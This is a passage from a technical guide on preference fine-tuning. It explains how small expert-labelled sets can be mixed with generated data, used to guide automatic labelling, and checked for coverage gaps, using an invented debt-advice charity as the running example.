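Jurenka and colleagues found that examples with more human input taught style, such as how to encourage a learner and when to pause, while the more synthetic examples filled gaps in substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake. The way they made the data helps explain this. In the role-play, when the program had the learner make a mistake, it also passed that mistake to the tutor model, so the tutor's replies could show a mistake being caught. The mathematics dialogues followed correct solutions. Teachers could not have written enough conversations to cover all those mistakes, but a few of their dialogues could show the same style repeatedly.

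The invented charity could divide the work similarly. One language model could play a client who leaves out a second debt, while another, told about the debt, plays the adviser. Hundreds of these conversations would show the adviser discovering the debt. The human advisers could then write a few dozen that show how to raise it without seeming to accuse the client.

The finding is still only the team's impression from building the models. Between models, they changed several types of data and used different versions and weights of the same datasets. They did not report scores for style and substance with and without each type of data. M4 had both a double weight on the golden conversations and a new base model, so we can't tell from these results what the doubling did. Jurenka and colleagues say that M4 basically differs from M3 only in its base.

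LearnLM-Tutor's developers checked whether it had lost any skills. It matched Gemini's scores on standard tests, including 0.72 on MMLU. Raters fully verified the facts in 93% of its factual turns, compared with 96% for Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teachers who compared whole conversations preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five broad questions, including which was more like an excellent human tutor. On a more detailed rubric, it improved significantly on only two items: asking questions that make the student think and giving the student openings to engage.

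The advantage of special training also shrank when the base model improved. M3 was far better than PaLM 2 on many measures, but LearnLM-Tutor's lead over the prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller. If a team builds a small set to correct the current model's faults, the next model may have fewer of them.

Seven months later, Google had changed its approach. *LearnLM* (2024) calls separate fine-tuning for each application impractical because of the cost, the maintenance and the speed at which base models improve. The team instead mixed its teaching data directly into Gemini's own post-training, so that the model would not forget its other skills. It also collected human preferences and added reinforcement learning, which improved the model's ability to follow teaching instructions much more than supervised fine-tuning had.

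Mixing the data this way creates a conflict, because a good tutor often withholds an answer that a general assistant should give. To resolve this, the team began every teaching conversation with a different system instruction, a developer message describing how the tutor behaves in that conversation. The model could then learn to withhold answers when instructed to and answer directly otherwise. Vague instructions made things worse because they did not help the model predict the tutor's replies, so it learned to ignore them.

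Teaching experts preferred the new model to Gemini 1.5 Pro, its starting point, with an average preference strength of 13%. This comparison is the closest measure of what the teaching data added, though it reflects all the changes made to the starting model, not just the mixing.

The charity cannot add data to the post-training of a commercial model, but it can use instructions in its own data. If each of its hand-selected pairs began with an instruction to ask about urgent risks before advising, generated pairs that reward immediate answers could do less harm, as long as they lacked that instruction. The charity would then have to include the instruction whenever the chatbot is in use.

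### Small sets at the end of training

Several projects have put their most expensive judgements last. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, built a system to help people write supportive replies in online mental-health communities. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it in three stages:

- They used SFT on 42,503 replies from r/SuicideWatch, a moderated forum on Reddit. These were the three top-scoring comments on each post, with a score of at least 2.
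- They used DPO on 4,390 pairs built from community votes. In some, a highly rated comment beat a poorly rated one from the same thread by at least 15 points. In others, a top comment was the preferred answer and a reply from the model itself was the rejected one.
- They used DPO again on 675 pairs from human ratings. People recruited online had rated replies from the forum, GPT-5-nano and the model on five qualities, and the reply with the higher average became the preferred answer.

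Kim and colleagues report modest gains from the last stage. Different people rated the models before and after it, on different posts, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-5-nano, which was rated in both rounds. On a five-point scale, the model scored 0.35 below GPT-5-nano in practical guidance before the last stage and 0.08 below it afterwards. Its small leads in empathy and connection barely changed. In safety, it went from 0.05 below to 0.10 below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The gain in practical guidance, the only clear one, may have come from GPT-5-nano, whose more practical replies were among the answers that people rated.

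The average reply also grew from 239 words to 331, a large side effect for a set of 675 pairs, even though the prompt used in training specified concise support.

The two preference stages partly contradicted each other. In the vote-based pairs, forum comments were always the preferred answers, even against the model's own replies. In the later ratings, forum comments scored far below both models, so they must usually have become the rejected answers. Using the ratings last was probably right here, since Kim and colleagues point out that votes can reflect popularity, or what feels good to bystanders, more than what helps the person in distress.

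The last stage of training for Eeyore, a chatbot that plays a client with depression so that counsellors can practise, used an even smaller set. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,042 real conversations, each with a profile of the client's symptoms and circumstances. The resulting model's replies fitted 96.0% of the profile's details on average, although only 31.7% of replies fitted all of them. Because the model already followed profiles well, two replies to the same prompt were often too similar to make a useful pair.

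To get more contrast, the researchers changed 30% of the details in a profile, for example by turning a severe symptom into a mild one, and had the model write the rejected answer from the altered version. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o judged that the preferred answer followed its profile better. The rejected answer also had to be reasonably probable under the original profile, which should reduce the problems caused by training against very improbable answers. Of 4,778 pairs, 1,933 passed both tests and were used in a first round of DPO.

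Ten mental-health professionals then talked with the trained model, which offered two replies at each turn, and chose the one closer to a real person with that profile. They made 317 judgements, and the researchers kept 250 for a second round of DPO, using the first-round model as the reference model. Because both replies came from the current model, the experts spent their time on faults that remained after the first round.

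Liu and colleagues limited each round to a single pass because, after one pass, the model already favoured the preferred answer in 100% of the pairs. This is a reason for caution about up-weighting, since a model can very quickly learn to rank a few hundred or a few thousand pairs correctly, and then learns little from further repetition except their exact wording.

In tests with 15 counsellors and psychology students, Eeyore scored higher on all five qualities than two simulators that used GPT-4o, though some of the differences were not significant. The researchers did not test the stages separately, so it is not known how much the 250 expert pairs added.

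Hand-selected pairs can also be mixed with other data in the last stage of training. Tang and colleagues noticed that, after supervised training, their reasoning model sometimes left out one of the markers that separate its deliberation from its answer. They already had 20,000 DPO pairs designed to discourage repetition and excessive length. They added 3,000 human-curated pairs in which the reasoning was consistent but one answer was better structured than the other, and trained on all 23,000 together. Marker errors on a set of test queries fell from 94 to 49, almost entirely because fewer markers were missing.

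The 3,000 pairs made up 13% of the data, the same share the invented charity's pairs would have if each were counted ten times. But these pairs were all different, so training did not have to repeat any of them ten times per pass. They also targeted a single fault. In a very long answer, a missing marker affects only a few tokens out of thousands, and ordinary pairs differ in so many other ways that the marker hardly affects the loss. Keeping the reasoning consistent across each pair makes the marker a much larger part of the difference.

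Even so, about half the errors remained. Tang and colleagues also did not train a model on the 20,000 other pairs alone, so some of the improvement may have come from those pairs. Formatting is also an easy case because anyone can see whether a marker is missing, while two debt advisers may disagree about whether an answer moralises.

### What a fixed budget buys

All these projects used both kinds of data without asking whether the money spent on people would have achieved more elsewhere. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowd workers. A generated pair cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarising forum posts. A budget of $100 therefore bought 76 human-labelled helpfulness pairs or about 9,800 generated ones.

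Labelling accounted for almost all of the cost of the generated data. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the helpfulness conversations for less than $16. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then judged each pair 32 times for $1,053, and the majority vote decided which answer was preferred.

The researchers trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. For human data, they added a budget of $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used DPO on the same pairs. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

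Most of the helpfulness gains from generated data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which more data stopped helping. Olmo's win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, as the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limited the gains, since one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all.

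HelpSteer3, the best source of human data, barely changed the models' performance at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best result from generated data for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched the best result from generated data for any of the three models. The conclusions stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumed cost of a human-labelled pair between $1.00 and $1.60.

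Results also varied widely between sources of human data. One source, SHP, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, much like the vote-based pairs in LLUMI. Training on it eventually made all three models worse than they were before training. SHP still gave worse results than HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistants' answers under written guidelines, even when the SHP data was restricted to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score.

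### A small set that made a model worse

The most worrying result for a small team concerns Qwen-2.5-7B, which could already summarise fairly well before training. Adding human-labelled pairs at first made it much worse:

| Human-labelled pairs | Cost | Win rate on summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
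| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

With 3,000 pairs, as many as the invented charity has, the model's win rate was still ten percentage points below where it started. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small set can disrupt an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. Poor answers in the training data would not fully explain the drop, because more data from the same source eventually raised the win rate above its original level. Olmo and Llama, which could barely summarise at the start, showed no such drop.

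Like Qwen, a finished assistant has many skills to lose. But 3,000 pairs may not always do harm. Summaries of Reddit posts are a narrow test, and Eeyore's researchers saw no obvious damage from a much smaller set, though they had no test that isolated its effect. A team should still test its chatbot on the same questions before and after training, rather than assume that expert examples can only help.

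### Why the mixtures failed to win

Banerjee and colleagues also split a $13,000 budget between human and generated data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Generated pairs are so cheap that they still outnumbered the human-labelled ones in most of these mixtures. For helpfulness, a 95/5 split bought 9,500 human-labelled pairs and about 64,000 generated ones, so only 13% of the pairs were human-labelled. At 99/1, the human share was about 44%.

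No mixture had an average win rate clearly above that of the better source alone. For Llama on summarisation, the mixtures scored 52–56%, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for generated data. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness. At some splits, one of its two runs slightly exceeded the best result from human data, but the average did not. Banerjee and colleagues advise developers to commit to one source.

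That advice goes further than the evidence. The researchers set a demanding standard by comparing each mixture with the best result that generated data had achieved at any budget. They also shuffled the two sources into a single run, without trying a final stage, and took the human pairs from general collections that were not chosen to correct the model's faults. They leave open whether small amounts of targeted human data could improve on the best results from generated data at lower cost, which is the most important question for a specialised chatbot.

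The study's tasks were also very different from those of a specialised chatbot. The instructions for judging helpfulness define a good response as one that tries to answer the user's question or provide useful information. By that standard, a judge could easily prefer eight budgeting tips to the charity's preferred reply about rent arrears, which is a single question about a formal notice. For summaries, the judge was told to ignore tone and voice. The study therefore provides little evidence about the qualities that hand-selected sets are usually built to teach.

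The judging seems reasonable within its own tasks. Two of the researchers each compared 50 pairs of answers per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. On helpfulness, for example, the two researchers agreed 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. Length alone doesn't explain the judge's choices either, since models trained on generated data wrote shorter answers on average than those trained on human data. But because the researchers used the same instructions as the judge, their agreement can only confirm that the judge follows those instructions, not that the instructions describe good conduct.

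Expert labels differ from crowd labels in price and purpose. Suppose an adviser's time costs the invented charity $30 an hour. A comparison that takes two minutes costs $1, but a preferred answer that takes the adviser 15 minutes to write costs $7.50. Three thousand such answers would cost $22,500, enough for more than two million generated pairs at the study's price. The charity would gain little from buying that many, because generated data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars' worth. If the labelling model favours immediate advice, the chatbot would only learn that preference more thoroughly from a larger set. The advisers' pairs would be better value if they covered cases the labelling model gets wrong, or were used to guide its labels.

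A team can test the arrangements on its own task fairly cheaply, because computing costs much less than the experts' time. The charity could hold back 200 enquiries and train one chatbot on the plain mixture, another with the charity's own pairs counted three times, and a third with a final stage that is half generated data. Its advisers would compare the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They would include the original chatbot's answers in case training had made things worse. They should separately check whether each version still hands over people at risk, since a chatbot could win most of the comparisons and fail on those few enquiries.

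## Using a small checked set to guide automatic labelling

A language model can label far more pairs than the invented charity's advisers can, but it applies its own standard for a good answer. The advisers can use their 3,000 pairs to show the model what they prefer and to find its mistakes. Labels that people have checked are called gold labels, and those that models supply, often with gold labels as a guide, are called silver labels. The charity could train its chatbot almost entirely on silver labels and still teach it what the advisers want, as long as the silver labels are accurate enough.

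### The labelling loop in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to train general-purpose reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all containing generated text, and kept 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

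First, language models describe each pair. The description covers the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge this particular pair. People correct the descriptions of the gold pairs. The first stage then goes through this loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and keep the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
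2. Run that model on the gold pairs. For each one, calculate p, the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the answer that people preferred.
3. For each gold pair, fetch similar pairs from a pool of unchecked ones, and fetch more where p is low. Similarity depends on the conversation and the description of the pair.
4. For each fetched pair, find gold pairs that resemble it and show up to eight of them, with their labels, to several LLM judges. Each model judges the pair repeatedly, and the combined verdict becomes the silver label.
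5. Add the new silver labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

The number of pairs to fetch in step 3 is k:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Here is the rule applied to four of the invented charity's gold pairs. Three have the same reward margins as in the earlier example, and the fourth, about a store card, is new.

| Gold pair | Reward margin | p | Calculation | Pairs fetched |
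| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money owed to a brother | −1.0 | 0.27 | wrong, so the maximum | 8 |
| "I can't see a way out any more" | 0.4 | 0.60 | 8 × 0.40 = 3.2 | 4 |
| A store card | 1.1 | 0.75 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 2 |
| Two months behind with the rent | 4.0 | 0.98 | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 | 1 |

The reward model gets the pair about the brother wrong, so the program looks for eight more like it. The model gets the pair about the store card right with a confidence of 0.75, so the program looks for only two more like that one. Like the selection scores, this rule doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so the charity might prefer to fetch eight pairs for every gold pair that hints at self-harm.

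### The second stage, without people

The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs, which already have labels from their original sources. Liu and colleagues train another reward model on the gold pairs alone. The program keeps a pair if its original label matches the preference predicted by this gold reward model and that of either the first-stage reward model or the LLM judges. To save money, the program runs the judges only when the first-stage model's prediction does not match the label.

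This left about 14 million discarded pairs. When Liu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the benchmark average rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

People then checked samples of both groups and agreed with 86% of the labels the program had kept and 92% of those it had swapped. When two of the company's older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were only 71% and 60%. An ordinary reward model could therefore get about two in five corrections wrong, so the filter needs to learn from the team's own gold labels.

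### How much the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the first round of the loop. LLM judges without gold examples raised the benchmark average by only 0.1 points over the starting reward model, while human labelling raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points over plain LLM labelling, about two fifths of the difference between plain LLM and human labelling. The benefit of human guidance grew over the rounds. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance scored 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version without it.

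How people labelled the pairs also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. When they also saw the descriptions, their labels added 1.1. The full protocol, which gave annotators detailed rules and let them use search engines and language models, added 3.2. Each method used a different group of pairs, and these groups had differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check. The first two gains may therefore not really differ, but the third is clearly larger.

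If the invented charity's advisers quickly click on whichever answer they like better, their labels may therefore make a poor standard. They would probably do better to first write down what counts as moralising, with examples. But over 70% of the pairs concerned information or code, where looking things up helps a lot, so better tools may do less for judgements of tone.

The agreement figures also suggest that tone is harder to judge. Without human guidance, LLM judges matched the gold labels on 75% of objective choices and 63% of subjective ones. With the full method, they matched 93% and 84%. If the charity's judges labelled 197,000 generated pairs for tone and agreed with the advisers 84% of the time, about 31,500 silver labels would still contradict them. At the unguided rate of 63%, about 73,000 would.

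### Would 3,000 gold pairs be enough?

Liu and colleagues had much more human data than a typical specialised team. They started from 80,000 pairs and report that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000. The true number may be nearer 100,000, since their annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that rate, labelling the invented charity's whole set would take about a week.

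Their reward models were also for general use, and the annotators prioritised clear, objective choices and discarded pairs they could not decide, so we can only infer that the method would help a specialised chatbot. Showing gold examples to LLM judges seems the part most likely to transfer, because each judgement needs only a few relevant examples, and 3,000 pairs about debt may cover debt in more detail than 100,000 general pairs. A gold reward model trained on 3,000 pairs would probably be much less reliable than theirs.

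### Sending only doubtful labels to people

A team can also let a language model label everything and ask people to correct only the labels that look wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 161,000 pairs of general dialogue and 93,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. Where the reward model still disagreed with a label, the label was probably wrong, because it conflicted with the pattern in the other labels.

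The program reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's predictions and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the machine labels that look most likely to be correct. Each new model detects different mistakes.

Human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs raised accuracy on separate test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These are roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels, about the size of a large hand-selected set. Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the dialogue data and had an LLM judge compare them with a model that had only had SFT:

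| Source of the dialogue labels | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling the doubtful 6% | 58.1% |
| People alone | 55.7% |

Deliberately choosing which pairs people reviewed clearly beat random sampling here, unlike in most of the tests of active selection. One likely reason is that every pair already had an automatic label, and finding probable mistakes in existing labels is easier than predicting which unlabelled pairs will improve a model most.

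However, Xu and colleagues used the datasets' existing human labels in this experiment instead of collecting new ones, and they altered those labels first. They trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed those that didn't match its predictions (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries). Many of the reversals were probably right, since the dialogue chatbot's win rate was 55.7% with the altered labels and 51.0% with the originals. But the reversals also removed the human judgements that are hard for a reward model to predict, which made the altered labels easier for another reward model to learn. Real advisers would make more of these hard-to-predict judgements, so 6% is probably optimistic.

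### Expanding a small set without more human labels

The cheapest approach is to train a model on the small set and let it label the rest. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset, and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them. The model then wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts, labelled the one with the higher implicit reward as preferred, and was trained on the resulting pairs. Two more rounds used 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. To limit the damage from bad labels, the training used less certain targets for the 10% of pairs on which the model was least confident.

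The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.68% after training on the 2,000 pairs to 21.13% after the three rounds. Adjusted for answer length, it rose from 9.03% to 15.39%, so much of the raw gain came with longer answers. The average answer grew from 901 characters before any preference training to 1,802 after the 2,000 pairs and 2,749 after two rounds of self-labelling. A debt advice chatbot could easily go wrong in this way, giving a long answer when it should ask one short question. Penalising length during labelling cut the average to 2,448 characters but also lowered the adjusted win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%.

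Part of the improvement may not come from the labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues tried the method without labelled pairs on a version of Mistral that could already follow instructions, and its win rate rose from 6.31% to 9.79%. Self-labelling can reinforce a model's existing preferences, including ones that a team building a specialised chatbot wants to remove.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, used labelled pairs to sort unpaired answers. Their method finds the cut-off score that best separates the preferred and rejected answers in the pairs, then treats unpaired answers above it as preferred and those below it as rejected. Training begins with the labelled pairs and gradually gives more weight to the sorted answers. With 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs, their method did better than strong standard methods did with 10%.

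The invented charity might use such a method on its advisers' old emails. But a single cut-off works only if scores for different enquiries are comparable, and preference pairs only compare answers to the same enquiry. A good reply to an unusual question could score below the cut-off because its wording is less predictable.

Both experiments used UltraFeedback's machine-made labels, so neither tested whether a few thousand choices by human experts would spread as well.

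### Writing principles and topics instead of labels

People can also guide how pairs are generated without comparing any answers. An early example is *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), which simplified Constitutional AI, an older method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The aim was a chatbot that would avoid a subject when instructed to. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might be told not to discuss American ones.

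GPT-4 proposed 200 topics, and the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. GPT-4 then suggested about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, which the researchers also filtered. Another language model wrote conversations in which the chatbot drifts from the permitted subject in a pair to the forbidden one, then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. The original reply became the rejected answer and the rewrite became the preferred one. This process produced 162,000 conversations from a few thousand human checks.

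Before training, a 13-billion-parameter model mentioned the forbidden subject in 34% of test replies, with or without an instruction to avoid it. After DPO on these pairs, the rate fell to 15% with the instruction, close to GPT-4's 13%, but stayed at 34% without it. The model had therefore learned to obey the instruction rather than to avoid particular subjects.

The invented charity could likewise have a model rewrite moralising replies to keep the advice and drop the judgement. The original and the rewrite would then differ mainly in the feature the advisers care about, although pairs that are too alike increase the risk of likelihood displacement. Checking the rewrites would also be harder than it was for Castricato and colleagues, who could use text matching to remove conversations in which the rewritten reply still named the forbidden subject. Moralising has no such simple test, so the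 charity would need its gold pairs to check whether the rewriting model had applied the principle correctly.

### How mistakes in the gold set multiply

Each of the charity's gold pairs would help set the standard for about 66 silver pairs. Random mistakes in the gold labels do limited harm. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at random and an LLM judge sees eight gold examples at a time. The chance that half or more of the eight are wrong is less than one in a thousand, so the judge will usually follow the correct ones.

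Consistent mistakes are far more damaging. Suppose one adviser labelled all 30 gold pairs about bailiffs and always preferred the answer that told people to pay at once, even when they should first have checked whether the debt was theirs. When a judge retrieves similar gold examples to label a new pair about bailiffs, most or all of them will contain the same mistake. If bailiffs also come up in 1% of the generated pairs, these 30 labels could spoil nearly 2,000 silver ones.

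The retrieval rule can make this worse. If the reward model correctly disagrees with a wrong gold label, the program counts the disagreement as the model's error and fetches eight more pairs of the same kind. The judges see the bad examples when they label these pairs, and the next reward model trains on their labels. Because the loop measures accuracy against the gold set, it then selects whichever version of the reward model best reproduces the mistake. Xu and colleagues saw a related risk in their own method, which puts hard cases first, because wrong human labels tend to end up among those cases. They therefore altered the datasets' labels before the experiment.

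When the charity rereads the gold pairs whose labels differ from the reward model's predictions, a second adviser should therefore relabel them without seeing the first adviser's choice. The advisers should also check a random sample of silver labels. If they checked 200 and agreed with 90%, their agreement rate across all the silver labels would probably be within about four percentage points of 90%. Silver labels on self-harm would again need a separate check.

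### When repeated curation backfires

Some teams repeatedly retrain a model on its own best outputs, as chosen by people. Earlier theoretical work showed that a single model trained this way moves steadily towards what those people prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models also train on each other's outputs.

One reason is that the second model's outputs may reflect different people's preferences. Another is that a change in the first model alters the second, whose outputs then feed back into the first. In the paper's worked example, a text model and an image model learn from each other. Two numbers describe the text model's behaviour, and its users care only about the first. Curation raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. After the effects pass through both models, the fall in the second number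 lowers the first by 1.5, so the users end up 0.5 worse off.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the numbers chosen, repeated training would move the models away from the stable point at which the calculation holds. A separate simulation gives better support. In it, more curation of one model improved both when they influenced each other weakly, but made the other model worse when the influence was strong, though the curated model still improved.

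Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain mathematical assumptions, the models stabilise if every round includes enough real data from a fixed source. The effect of synthetic data on the models' final alignment is then at most proportional to its share of the training data. The required amount of real data depends on properties of the models that a small team could not easily measure.

The invented charity would not face this problem if it trained one chatbot with labels from an unchanging LLM judge. The problem could arise if the charity also retrained the judge on the chatbot's answers, or exchanged generated conversations with another charity whose chatbot followed different rules. In either case, the charity should include its original gold pairs and some new real enquiries in every round. It should also compare each new chatbot with both the first version and the previous one,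 because a slow decline is easy to miss from one round to the next.

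## Situations the set does not contain

Even with perfect labels, the invented charity's 3,000 pairs would be a small sample of what people in debt write and what a chatbot might reply. Some users will send enquiries unlike any in the set, and others will send a familiar enquiry but get a reply that the advisers never compared with another. Coverage is the extent to which training examples include the prompts and answers that occur in use. A team can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many prompts are missing. Missing answers are harder to deal with, because the DPO loss is calculated only from answers in the set.

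### Missing prompts

If a situation comes up in a share q of all conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include no case of it is (1 − q)^n. For a set of 3,000:

| How often the situation occurs | Average number in the set | Chance of none | Set size for a 95% chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 | 22% | about 6,000 |
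| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% | about 30,000 |

Situations that are each rare can together be common. Suppose the invented charity's users bring 1,000 different problems that each occur once in 10,000 conversations. Together these problems account for a tenth of all conversations, and a random set of 3,000 conversations would miss about 740 of them. If the chatbot handled 50,000 conversations a year, about 3,700 would concern a problem missing from the set.

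The charity can estimate this share without knowing what is missing, using a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of situations that appear exactly once in a random sample, divided by the size of the sample. If 150 situations appeared once among 3,000 enquiries, about 5% of new enquiries would concern a situation that the sample lacks. The rule works only for random samples, so it can't be applied to a set like NADA, whose scholars chose prompts that models failed on.

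Choosing examples by hand adds missing situations only if someone thinks of them. An adviser who has worked with victims of financial abuse, for example, could write 20 enquiries from people whose partner reads their messages, even if such people rarely write in.

A chatbot can still answer well when its preference set contains no similar prompt. Most of the test questions in the PALMS experiment resembled nothing in its training set, and the fine-tuned models still applied the positions they had learned. To test whether its own chatbot does this, the invented charity should hold back whole situations as well as random enquiries. It could train one version without any of the pairs about bailiffs, then check whether that version still asks before it advises someone who has had a bailiff's letter. A random test sample consists mostly of familiar situations, so it would overstate how well the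 chatbot handles new ones.

### Missing answers

Now take an enquiry that is in the set, the one about rent arrears, and suppose that only three replies are possible. A asks about a formal notice, B moralises, and C tells the man to cover the rent with another loan. The advisers preferred A to B and never saw C. With invented probabilities for the reference model and β at 0.1, here are two chatbots that training might produce:

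| | A | B | C | Difference between log-ratios | DPO loss | Drift from the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Careful chatbot | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.09 |
| Reckless chatbot | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.693 | 0.659 | 1.19 |

The reckless chatbot recommends another loan nine times out of ten, but it has the same loss as the careful one. Both chatbots make A twice as probable as B, and that ratio is the only thing about a chatbot that affects the loss.

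They do differ in the last column, which gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers that the chatbot itself writes. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective that penalises this divergence. But the DPO loss is computed only on answers in the pairs, so it does not measure how far the chatbot has drifted on C.

Training starts from the reference model and moves in small steps, so one pair is unlikely to produce anything as extreme as the reckless chatbot. But the loss does not prevent it, and probability does move to unseen answers in practice. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose.

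### What theory says about coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage different methods need. They assume that both answers in each pair come from the reference model, so an answer that this model rarely gives will rarely appear in the data. Their stronger condition, global coverage, requires a number C such that

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

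for every prompt x, every answer y and every model π that training could produce. With C at 100, for example, no answer could become more than 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model. Local coverage requires such a limit only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample also has three answers, and the reference model never gives the third, C. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for A and B are both too low by a small amount δ. The probabilities of A and B are then multiplied by e^(−δ/β), and the remainder goes to C. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives C a probability of about 10%, and an error of 0.05 gives it 39%. Because the reference model never gives C, the KL divergence is infinite, and the chatbot's score on the original goal is minus infinity.

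When global coverage holds, a model trained with DPO is guaranteed to score within order C√ε of the best possible score, where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards.

Online methods, in which the chatbot writes answers during training and a reward model scores them, need only local coverage. The KL penalty applies to the answers the chatbot has just written. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, which limits how far the chatbot can drift. The guarantee has the same form as DPO's, but its value of C is never larger and may be much smaller.

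The proof shows that a terrible model can satisfy DPO's requirements, but not that training will find such a model or that DPO usually fails. A real language model also gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so the infinities become very large numbers. If each of an answer's 40 tokens has a probability of 10%, the whole answer has a probability of 10^−40. Global coverage then holds formally, but C may be so large that the guarantee is useless. The online guarantee can be weak too, because a model with a limited KL divergence may still make some answers exponentially more probable, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

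The theory makes several other assumptions that matter for a hand-selected set. It treats an answer as a single choice, assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and leaves out how training searches for a solution. It also assumes that answers come from the reference model, whereas the invented charity's advisers wrote many of theirs. Most importantly, it assumes that the training prompts are a fair sample of the prompts in use, so the theorems cover missing answers but not missing prompts.

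### Adding the chatbot's own answers

Song and colleagues used their analysis to develop hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each step, the program calculates the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It then has the chatbot answer some prompts and compares each answer's probability under the chatbot and the reference model. These on-policy answers don't need to be labelled. If an answer has become much more probable than it was under the reference model, the program lowers its probability.

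The researchers tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, using two Pythia models, and on general chat, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
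| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

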